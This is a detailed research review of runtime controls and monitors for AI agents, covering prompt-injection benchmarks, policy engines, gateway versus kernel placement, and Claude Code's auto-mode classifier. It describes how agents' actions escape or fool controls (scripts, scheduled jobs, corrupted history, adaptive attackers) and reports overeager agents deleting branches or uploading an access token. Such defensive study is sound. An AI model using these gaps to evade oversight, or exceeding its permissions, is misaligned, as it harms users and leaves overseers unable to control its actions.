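The evaluation included a system of five agents that search a US drug-label database for evidence of side effects. The policy required each agent to get a supervisor's approval for its own session before querying the database. With GPT-4.1, the system made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE. FORGE blocked all such queries, and the agents then asked for approval and tried again. The system gave the right answer in all 15 trials with and without FORGE, but FORGE increased the average running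 time from 59 to 67 seconds.

The AgentDojo experiment was larger and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, each repeated five times. In every row of the table below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. This defence alone cut attack success from 25.2 to 14.1 per cent.

| Added control | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
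|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The tool filter is a list of permitted tools that a model draws up from the user's request. The strict flow rules forbid any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The more selective provenance rules check whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. AgentDojo counts some attempted attacks as successes even when FORGE has blocked them. Excluding these, the attack success rate under the provenance rules is 0.2 per cent, and the remaining successes involve the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. The average run took 5.9 seconds with no added control, 7.7 with the provenance rules and 10.2 with the strict ones.

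Whether these rules are worth having depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 tasks and 100 of them contain an attack like those in AgentDojo. Going by the table, the provenance rules would prevent about 13 successful attacks, but the agent would fail about 21,000 ordinary tasks that it would otherwise have completed. The tool filter would prevent 11 attacks and cause about 10,000 such failures. A company might still choose the provenance rules if one leak could ruin it, but most would probably begin with the filter.

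The FORGE team tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 50 airline and 114 shop tasks from τ²-bench, with four attempts at each. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the shop tasks. GPT-5.2's success rate on the airline tasks rose by 14.5 percentage points, while Gemini's fell by 1.5.

The difference between the benchmarks probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. An airline agent that breaks policy has usually failed its task already, so correctly blocking the action rarely lowers the success rate. In AgentDojo, the agent often has to act on text written by strangers, and the attacks arrive in that kind of text too.

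Policy checks added little delay in the customer-service tests. The median check took less than a millisecond, and average task time rose by at most about 8 per cent for any model.

### What is lost when the agent has a command line

FORGE and Agent-C work best when tool calls have named arguments. Many agents, especially those that write software, use a general command line instead. An example in *Tether* shows that a rule against uploading copies of a sensitive file can then be enforced only approximately.

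The example uses Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon whose rules can refer to past events. A policy for the assistant would be meant to stop it from uploading its user's bank statements, including renamed copies, without blocking other uploads.

If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, each copy event records its source and destination. A Dogwood rule can then block the upload of any file that the agent copied from the statements in the past 24 hours and has not rewritten since. If the agent has only a command line, Dogwood can only match a past command by its exact text or match any command at all. The rule therefore has to quote the copying command word for word, and it misses every other command with the same effect.

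The version for separate tools also has gaps. It covers only one copy, so a copy of a copy needs another rule. If there are three ways to copy a file and the company wants to cover chains of up to three copies, it needs 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns. It could instead block uploads of any file written after the agent opened the statements, but this would also stop harmless uploads. This illustrative example comes from the designers of a competing engine, who give no measurement of how often the problem arises.

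Their own engine, also called Tether, ignores the text of a command and looks at what it does:

1. Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and holds back any network requests.
2. It translates the record into a short list of standard actions, such as "copy" and "upload".
3. It checks these actions against the policy, using a label on each file.
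4. If the policy allows everything, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

This is a practical version of the edit automaton's buffer from the previous section. A simplified rule reads:

`on uploadNet(src, dest) if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public then allow else deny`

Here σ[src, content] is the label on the file's contents, and the rule allows an upload only if that label is no more restrictive than "Public". When the agent copies the bank statements, the copy inherits their "Sensitive" label, so this one rule covers any number of copies.

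Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The team proved seven properties of its test policy, including that data labelled "Secret" never leaves the local network, however long the agent runs. The proofs apply to the list of standard actions, so if the tracing misses a system call, the list is wrong and the proofs no longer describe what the agent did.

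### How Tether performed

The Tether experiments replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which software agents either do only their assigned work or also pursue a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones, a false-block rate of 4.7 per cent. In 50 of these, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. In another 17, the agent had done something like search every file on the machine, so Tether had to treat the secret files as read.

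These results cover only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. According to *Tether*, 28 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22 per cent of LinuxArena runs are beyond any formal monitor because recognising the harm requires understanding the content, as with a malicious change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. A further 36 and 72 per cent, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can detect and block outright but cannot yet follow data through.

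The perfect score is also partly due to how the team wrote the policy. A language model drafted the rules, the team tried them on benchmark runs, and the model revised them until they met the safety properties without blocking too much harmless work. The figures therefore measure how well the policy fits benchmarks used to develop it, and they might be considerably worse on a new company's agents.

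Most attacks in these experiments were fixed in advance, but Tether's team also ran a small test with an adaptive attacker. They told Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past the monitor on ten tasks, with up to fifteen rounds at each. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time against an early version of Tether and never against the third, after the team had fixed the gaps it exposed. The test is a good way to find bugs but a weak measurement, because if the ten tasks are the independent trials, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent. The test also excluded any action that Tether was not designed to handle, which a real attacker could use.

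The team gives no figure for Tether's delay, though it says that tracing slowed the experiments and that faster methods exist.

### Do rules about history beat rules about single calls?

In a paper for a November 2026 workshop, Kekatos and colleagues studied this question using logs of attacks. They fed the logs to MonPoly, an existing program that checks sequences of events against formulas about their order and timing. They did not run any agents during the study.

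The experiments began with five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. At least one rule raised an alarm on 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8 per cent) and on 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks against GPT-4o (70.1 per cent). The rules also raised alarms on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3 per cent).

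Although these rules refer to earlier events, this did not affect the AgentDojo results. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. A rule against payments without earlier approval therefore flags every payment, and a list of forbidden words would work just as well. In the banking tasks, where honest users also make payments, the rules caught 97 per cent of successful attacks but also flagged 79 per cent of harmless runs.

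Checking actions against past records reduced false alarms when the logs contained relevant information, but it also reduced detection. Rewriting the payment rule to flag a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account records cut false alarms in banking from 44 to 24 per cent and detection from 79 to 70 per cent. A similar rule for emails to unknown addresses cut false alarms from 15 to 11 per cent and detection from 42.5 to 39.2 per cent.

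The banking comparison covers only 25 harmless runs, and the number with false alarms fell from 11 to 6. Across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the new rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs. It could not add any, because it flags only transfers that the old rule also flagged. Rules about history can therefore be more precise than rules about single calls, but this one still interrupts about a quarter of harmless banking tasks, which is too many for a good gate.

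Using history also lets an attacker fool the rule by corrupting that history. In one test, the team added a line to each log that made the attacker's account or address look like an existing contact. The rule then accepted 94 per cent of the bank transfers and 99 per cent of the emails it had previously flagged. When the team changed the rule to rely only on answers to lookups the agent had actually made, the added lines no longer fooled it, and detection stayed the same. An attacker who controlled the directory itself could still get past the rule.

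A recording of an agent's run cannot show how the agent would have responded to a block. The general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52 per cent of successful AgentDojo attacks, but a live agent blocked at that point might have given up or found another way to do the same thing. The two assistants in the previous section, for example, had identical logs until a gate blocked them, so those logs could not have shown how their reactions would differ. Tether's benchmark results have the same weakness. The FORGE, Agent-C and airline experiments ran live agents, so their results include reactions to blocks.

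A benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks looks feasible and could test approval rules properly. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 τ-bench conversations and found that the customer had given permission before a change in 52.5 per cent of them, compared with only 3 of the 483 STAC attacks. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so researchers can't use it alone to measure how many a rule would catch.

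### How often the rules are wrong

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the rules themselves or had a model write them. They knew their own systems well and could often see the benchmark, yet they still made mistakes. A company's staff would have less information to work from.

The most direct evidence is an audit in *Reason Less, Verify More* of five checks, the four from its main experiment and one the team had considered adding. The team compared each action the checks blocked with the known correct solution to the task, and counted a block as wrong if that solution included the action.

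| Check | Blocks | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Of the 320 blocks, 63 (about 20 per cent) were wrong. Without the cancellation check, the figure is 40 per cent. The baggage check was almost always wrong, but it was part of a set of checks that raised the agent's success rate by 12 points, so a company that looked only at the overall result would have kept it. The same team's checks for the shop contained a programming error that blocked corrected requests the shop's own tools would have accepted.

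Small errors in matching tool names can also change the results. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by searching tool names for word fragments. One fragment, "ack", was meant to catch acknowledgements but also matched unrelated Slack tools. Their rules also misclassified some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Fixing both errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent and lowered false alarms from 31.7 to 29.3 per cent. In a separate check, the corrected method exactly matched the team's hand labels for 47 of 54 tool names.

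Errors in a rule can be easy to overlook. The assistant's daily cap allows a payment that brings the total to exactly $1,000. If the author writes the rule to block totals of "at least $1,000" instead of "more than $1,000", the gate will block the roofer's last $300, and tests that use only large overpayments won't reveal the mistake.

Kamath and colleagues report that leading language models can translate ordinary language into Agent-C's rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also uses a language model to translate written policies into rules, and warns that the translation may drop a condition, misstate one or add a rule that isn't in the policy. It recommends checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement.

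Formal proofs can catch some of the remaining errors. If Tether's policy had allowed secret data to leave the network, the attempt to prove that it didn't would have failed. But a proof assumes the labels are correct. If someone forgets to label the bank statements as sensitive, the policy can satisfy all seven properties and still let the assistant upload them.

None of these studies asked the staff of an ordinary company to write rules for their own agent and then counted the errors. *Reason Less, Verify More* proposes the more modest improvement of finalizing the checks in advance and running them on tasks that the people who wrote the checks have not seen.

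## Measurements of which agent actions reach the control

A correct rule has no effect on an action that never reaches the gate. Suppose the assistant has paid the roofer $700 through its payment tool, and the gate correctly enforces the $1,000 daily cap. If the assistant also has a command line, it can write a script that connects directly to the bank and sends the roofer another $5,000 without the gate receiving a request. The gate's counter stays at $700, so the gate will still allow another $300 through the payment tool, even though the day's payments already total $5,700.

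Anderson required that a reference monitor always be invoked so that no action could bypass it. Most benchmarks cannot show whether a control meets this requirement. *ActPlane*, a preprint by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that these benchmarks test controls at the point where the model makes a tool call, so they don't measure actions that take another route. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tried to measure those actions in *guardscope*, also a preprint.

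### Fifteen paths and eight placements

An action path is a route from the model's decision to its effect on the world. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 by studying how actions take effect in real harnesses. They used AI models to help propose and review candidate lists. Nobody has proved the list is complete.

The study then considers eight arrangements, starting with one in which no control is applied to the agent. Three use a gateway, a separate program between the harness and its tool servers. The plain gateway handles only calls to tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP. A stricter version adds a firewall that blocks the agent's other network connections, and the strictest also sends calls to local tool servers through the gateway.

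Three more arrangements put the control inside the harness. One uses the harness's own permission system, another adds a gateway in front of that system, and the third runs a policy engine whenever the harness dispatches a tool call. The eighth arrangement puts the control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must use to open files, start other programs or access the network.

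Toyoda and colleagues worked out the expected result for each path and placement. An action is "checked" if its route crosses the control, "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as the firewall, blocks it, and "bypassed" if it takes effect without crossing the control or being blocked. Some results depend on how a company has connected its systems.

| Action path | Plain gateway | Strictest gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
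|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that runs inside the harness and changes only its memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| File or network operation by the harness's own code | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program that the harness starts and waits for | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Program that keeps running after the call returns | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
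| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request to a helper program on the same machine | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server that runs as a child process | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server over another local channel | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
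| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Task handed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job left with a scheduler or background service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Model output that the harness acts on without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
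| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

The plain gateway is certain to check one path, the strictest gateway three, the harness's permission system five, and the kernel 13. Adding a gateway to the permission system, or using a policy engine inside the harness instead, covers the same five paths.

A control placed anywhere above the kernel misses five paths: operations by the harness's own code, programs that outlive the call, local helper programs, scheduled jobs, and requests from a tool server. A scheduled job could break the assistant's revocation rule. If the assistant arranges on Monday for the computer to email the accountant every Friday, and the user revokes its access on Wednesday, the system's scheduler still sends the email on Friday. The gate may have checked the request to create the job, but it cannot check the email.

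### How to read the counts

A plain gateway covers everything an assistant does if the assistant can act only through HTTP tool servers, so covering one path in 15 does not mean covering 7 per cent of an agent's actions. A company can therefore improve coverage by removing paths, such as the command line, as well as by adding controls.

The counts also depend on how the researchers divided the paths. They say that when the harness's own code performs an operation, there is no dispatch for a harness control to inspect. But their example is the file-reading and file-editing tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and they say elsewhere that this path includes a tool call. If a harness can check that call, the number of paths it can check rises to six, leaving only four that it can't.

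The opposite problem affects programs that the harness starts and waits for. The study counts everything such a program does as checked because the harness checked its launch, but the harness may approve a script called "build report" without any information about which files it will open.

Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products by placement, mostly from documentation. Gateways were the largest group. FORGE, AgentSpec and Progent, the rule systems from the previous section, all run inside the harness process. FORGE's low attack rates on AgentDojo therefore apply to actions the harness dispatches, and the same agent might do considerably worse with a command line. ActPlane was the only tool in the classification that checks policy in the kernel, although some isolation products block actions there.

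### What happened when the researchers ran the controls

The experiments used 15 actions, seven of which were tool calls. The other eight included writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and connecting directly to the network. Together, these actions covered only four of the 15 paths. A script fed the actions to Pi, an agent harness, so that every placement was tested on the same ones.

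Toyoda and colleagues compared the control's log with a record from Tracee, a separate sensor that follows kernel events, because the control's log would not include actions it had missed. They counted an action as bypassed if it appeared in Tracee's record but the control had made no decision about it. If the control reported denying an action, Tracee's record had to show that the action had not happened. Before each run, the software also tried a forbidden action and waited until the control refused it, because a control that was still starting up would have appeared to have poor coverage.

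The gateway tests used the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. By itself, the gateway checked only the HTTP tool calls. Adding the firewall blocked the two direct network connections, and routing local tool servers through the gateway let it check the remaining tool calls.

The controls inside the harness checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. Adding a gateway in front did not change this. If violations were spread evenly over these 15 actions, a control that checked only the tool calls and missed 5 per cent of the violations among them would stop about 44 per cent of all violations.

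ActPlane, the kernel-level tool, also checked seven actions and let eight through unchecked. It allowed six of those seven and denied one, a program launch, by killing the program as it started. The unchecked actions were all seven of the tool calls and one network message sent over UDP, a protocol that doesn't set up a connection first.

The runs by Toyoda and colleagues support the derived results for the gateways and the harness, but not fully for the kernel, although the paper describes them as confirming the results. The table above lists the kernel as checking all four paths tested. In the runs, the kernel control ActPlane covered one path completely, caught one of the two actions on another, and missed both kinds of tool call. A kernel control acts only on events to which its developers have attached a hook, a small piece of code that runs when the event occurs. The figure of 13 is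 therefore an upper limit for a control with every relevant hook, and no product in the study came near it.

ActPlane was also awkward to install. It failed to load on two of the three Linux kernel versions the team tried.

### What the runs leave open

The classifications of the other 11 paths, including every path marked "depends", are based on reasoning alone. Of the five paths that are supposed to escape every control above the kernel, the experiments tested only operations by the harness's own code. The reasoning for scheduled jobs and background programs seems roughly sound, since a gateway cannot inspect traffic that never reaches it, but a test might still reveal surprises like ActPlane's missing tool calls.

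The tests replayed actions without running a language model, which made the placements easy to compare. The plain gateway produced the same counts with a second harness, OpenClaw. But replayed actions cannot show how often a real agent uses each path or, like the recorded runs in the previous section, how it would respond to a block.

"Checked" also doesn't mean that the control made the right decision. The airline baggage check from the previous section was almost always wrong, yet every action it blocked would count as checked here. Toyoda and colleagues leave the quality of decisions and resistance to attackers for later work.

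### Seeing more actions and understanding less about them

A gateway reads the contents of a tool call. When the assistant pays the roofer, the gateway receives the name of the transfer tool, the recipient and the amount, so it can apply the daily cap. A control in the harness can also use the conversation that led to the call.

The kernel's record might show that a process connected to the bank's address, but the message is encrypted, so the record doesn't distinguish a $400 payment from a $4,000 one or from a request for the balance. The record also includes events from unrelated programs on the same computer. However, if a script opens a file containing the user's bank statements, the kernel handles that request, while the gateway receives nothing.

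To estimate how much this lack of meaning matters, Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, collected the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. The files contained 1,361 policies. A language model sorted the policies, and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

| What a control needs in order to apply the policy | Share of policies | Example |
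|---|---|---|
| An understanding of reasoning or communication | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38% | Follow a preferred coding style |
| One operating-system event | 29% | Never push changes directly to the main branch |
| A history of events | 16% | Run the tests before committing a change |

A control like ActPlane can enforce the policies about events and their history, which make up 45 per cent of the total, but only after someone works out what each policy means in a particular project. For example, the kernel can't enforce "run the tests" without the name of the test program. The share might be lower for an assistant that handles payments, because its most important rules concern amounts and recipients.

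Within that 45 per cent, a kernel control has an advantage. Zheng and colleagues took 38 of the policies and had a coding agent generate 114 runs that broke them and 76 that complied. ActPlane detected 77 per cent of the violations. Three systems that examine prompts or tool calls detected between 34 and 40 per cent, and almost none of the violations hidden inside a harmless-looking program. Counting a program as checked once the harness has approved its launch therefore overstates what the harness checks.

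ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, and the other systems with 24 to 28. Nearly all of ActPlane's mistakes came from rules that a language model had written too broadly when translating the policies. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and another language model judged the outcomes.

The experiment also helps show how much an explanation adds to a block, which the airline tests left open. An ordinary refusal from the kernel reaches the agent as a generic error. When ActPlane explained which policy the agent had broken, the agent eventually complied in 86 of the 114 violating runs. With the same engine and no explanation, it complied in only 27, even though the detection rate was almost the same. However, the version with explanations interfered with more compliant runs than the version without them, which interfered with only one.

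A larger test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Without a control, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The 28 it missed included harmful messages, harmful text in files that the agent was allowed to write, and changes inside a separate service, such as a database, where ActPlane had no suitable hook. ActPlane also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that had been safe without it.

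### Connecting a tool call to its effects

A monitor could try to collect both kinds of information. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with collecting them separately. One monitor records that a script ran successfully, another records that a process wrote to a file, and neither record shows whether the user wanted the write.

AgentSight reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts them, and collects kernel events at the same time. It links messages to events by checking whether the agent started the process, whether the event came within about half a second of the model's response, and whether the same file names or addresses appear in both. It then uses a second language model to look for suspicious behaviour. AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9 per cent across three coding tasks.

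These clues fail for the Friday email because the system's scheduler starts the process days after the model's response, when the agent may no longer be running. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches a label to whatever the agent touches. If the agent writes a scheduled job after an exchange with the model, the file gets that exchange's label. When the scheduler opens the file on Friday, its process inherits the label, and so does the network connection that sends the email.

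AgentLoupe traced delayed actions to their origin in two case studies and slowed three coding tasks by 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it attaches a label wrongly or loses one. Labels can also spread so widely that they stop being informative, which is also why FORGE's strict rules blocked so many ordinary tasks. Both systems only observe, so they could help the user find out why the accountant received an email after the revocation, but they would not have stopped the email.

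### Why a second control may not widen coverage

Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system lets the company see the exact request that left the harness for each HTTP tool call. The harness was already checking those calls, so the number of checked paths stays at five. Scheduled jobs and local helper programs pass through neither control, and they would also bypass a third control at the same level.

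Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls above the kernel adds information but no coverage. This is true of the five escaping paths and the combination they tested, but it is too strong as a general rule, because their table suggests exceptions. A gateway, unlike the harness's permission system, can check a call that one tool makes to another tool server if the company routes the call through it. A firewall stops direct network connections that the harness would miss.

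Combining the harness with the kernel should help much more. In the measured runs, the harness controls checked the seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have covered everything except the UDP message. This study did not test that combination. It would also leave part of the original problem unsolved, because the kernel still could not detect how much money the script was sending to the bank.

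### Seven points in the agent's loop

The placements above concern the route an action takes. A control's power also depends on when it can intervene. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a preprint posted in June, divides the agent's loop into seven mediation points, which for the assistant would be:

1. **Plan formation:** it decides to read the invoice, pay the roofer and email the accountant.
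2. **Context retrieval:** it fetches the invoice.
3. **Tool selection:** it chooses the transfer tool.
4. **Argument generation:** it fills in the roofer's name and $400.
5. **Action commit:** the call leaves for the bank.
6. **Output return:** the bank's response comes back.
7. **Audit emission:** the system seals its record of the action.

Action commit is the last chance to stop the payment without reversing it. Earlier controls can prevent problems that are hard to recognise at that point. A control at plan formation could flag a plan to read bank statements and email a stranger, even if the rules allow each step on its own. A control at context retrieval could limit the assistant to the one invoice it needs.

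Tallam proposes a measure called mediation coverage, which is the share of seven points in an agent's operation where a control can intervene. A gate that acts only at action commit scores one in seven. According to Tallam, every agent runtime allows intervention at action commit, but few expose plan formation, and support for context retrieval, tool selection and argument generation is inconsistent. Tallam gives no survey of runtimes to support this, and the accompanying software simulates the agent instead of connecting to a real one. The claim is still plausible, since many agents never produce a separate plan that a control could inspect.

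A low score matters more for some policies than for others. The daily cap needs only information available at action commit, so a gate that scores one in seven is enough for it. Even a control present at all seven points could miss the Friday email, because the points all lie inside the agent's loop and the scheduler sends the email after the loop has ended.

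## Model-based monitors in tests and in production

A control that receives an action still has to decide whether to allow it. The recipient rule needs a judge to recognise personal data, and a rule such as "do only what the user asked for" needs one to interpret the user's words.

### Dividing a policy between code and a judge

The preprint *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate called JevAct. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the written policy into program code and a list of yes-or-no questions. The code determines what it can from the tool records, such as dates, amounts and counts. A judge answers the questions, which are about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation.

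The gate counts the judge's answer as "no" only if the judge gives "yes" a probability of 5 per cent or less. When the gate rejects a proposal, the agent receives an explanation and tries again. After two rejections, the gate lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked, so a persistent agent can still break the policy.

On τ²-bench's telecom-support tasks, all eight agents improved, and the average share of tasks they solved on all three attempts rose by 16.9 percentage points. Much of this gain may come from a check that stops agents from giving up too early, which has little to do with blocking forbidden actions. The airline tasks are a better test of policy enforcement, and the share rose for four of six agents on them and fell for two.

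### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. The company worried about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users could also switch the prompts off, which left nothing to stop a harmful command. In two incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

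Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Each tool call takes one of three routes:

- File reads and searches run without a check because they change nothing.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, on the grounds that the developer can review them later in the project's version history.
- The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

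Users can write rules that approve particular commands in advance. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because they would let almost anything bypass the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, since an agent might claim that the user had already approved an action and cause the classifier to allow it. Anthropic also removes tool results, because attackers' text usually arrives in them. Under this design, the doctored invoice could influence the assistant, but its text would never reach the classifier. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

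If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up, because the tool results have been removed from its input. Anthropic accepted this limitation to make the classifier harder to attack with planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier also did worse on overeager actions when its input included the agent's explanations and the tool results.

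The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. One rule covers installing scheduled jobs, so auto mode might stop an agent from setting up the Friday email in the previous section, although it could not check the email itself. A few narrow exceptions allow actions such as installing software that the project already lists.

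Under the instructions on consent, anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission.

After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the user again, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface.

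### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before release.

| Test set | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also clears some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped.

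The 17 per cent corresponds to nine misses in 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The first-stage figure of 6.6 per cent doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The choice of cases adds further uncertainty, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also find harder to catch. Anthropic does not report how many of the 10,000 calls were reads and project edits that skip the classifier. If half were, the false-block rate among the calls the classifier judged would be 0.8 per cent.

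In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

A 17 per cent miss rate also weakens the limit of three denials in a row. If the errors were independent, an agent that tried a forbidden action three times would have a 43 per cent chance of getting it through at least once. In practice the classifier would probably often make the same decision each time, so the chance is likely to be lower.

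### Ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test in April 2026, missing 81 per cent of unsafe actions (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, preprint).

The test consisted of 128 requests for four kinds of task: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The wording ranged from exact commands to vague hints. In a typical request, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where a colleague has a job with nearly the same name. A fixed policy determined which targets each request covered. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something, and another model compared each action with the policy. A person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44.

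| Route | Unsafe actions | Missed | Permitted actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

The unchecked file edits are a coverage problem. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, the agent directly edited the file where the test environment listed its jobs or stored objects. The benchmark counted this as a deletion. At most companies that list would be on a remote server, and editing a local file would delete nothing, so this part of the result may overstate the risk for an ordinary project. However, Ji and colleagues point out that some project files control real systems, such as files that define which servers a company runs.

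However, the edits explain only a small part of the gap between 17 and 81 per cent, since the miss rate without them is still 70 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions arose in ordinary work, whereas the benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. For example, `job-dev-4812-a` belongs to the user and `job-dev-4812-s` does not, and the agent learns this from tool results that the classifier never receives. Ray's theorem about judges implies that no cleverer rule can make up for information missing from the input.

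The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The classifier missed 94 per cent of unsafe actions when the request named a single target, and 78 per cent when it described a broad group. It may be reacting to bulk operations without checking whether each target is the user's, although the mix of chores also differed between the two kinds of request. In production environments it blocked a larger share of both safe and unsafe actions. Misses fell from 88 to 75 per cent there, while false blocks rose from 9 to 35 per cent.

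Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7 to 32.8 per cent, a small gain given how many actions it blocked. Ji and colleagues ran each request once, with one model and invented tasks, and they warn against treating 81 per cent as the rate in everyday use. But a company whose agents manage shared clusters has more reason to worry about that figure than one whose agents edit a website.

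### Commands that hide their effects

The classifier can also lack information about what a command does. For example, `make clean` runs instructions stored in a project file, so the same command might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) introduces 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a harmful tool. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and auto mode blocked the necessary command in 3.9 per cent of the safe versions. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks, 14.8 per cent ended in harm.

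These are rates of harm rather than miss rates, since an agent sometimes avoids the harm without any help. Without an approval system, the rates were 71.6 and 19.7 per cent, but the team measured those in a different harness, so the difference isn't purely the effect of auto mode. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the experiment tests auto mode's rules and inputs rather than Anthropic's own model, which might do better or worse.

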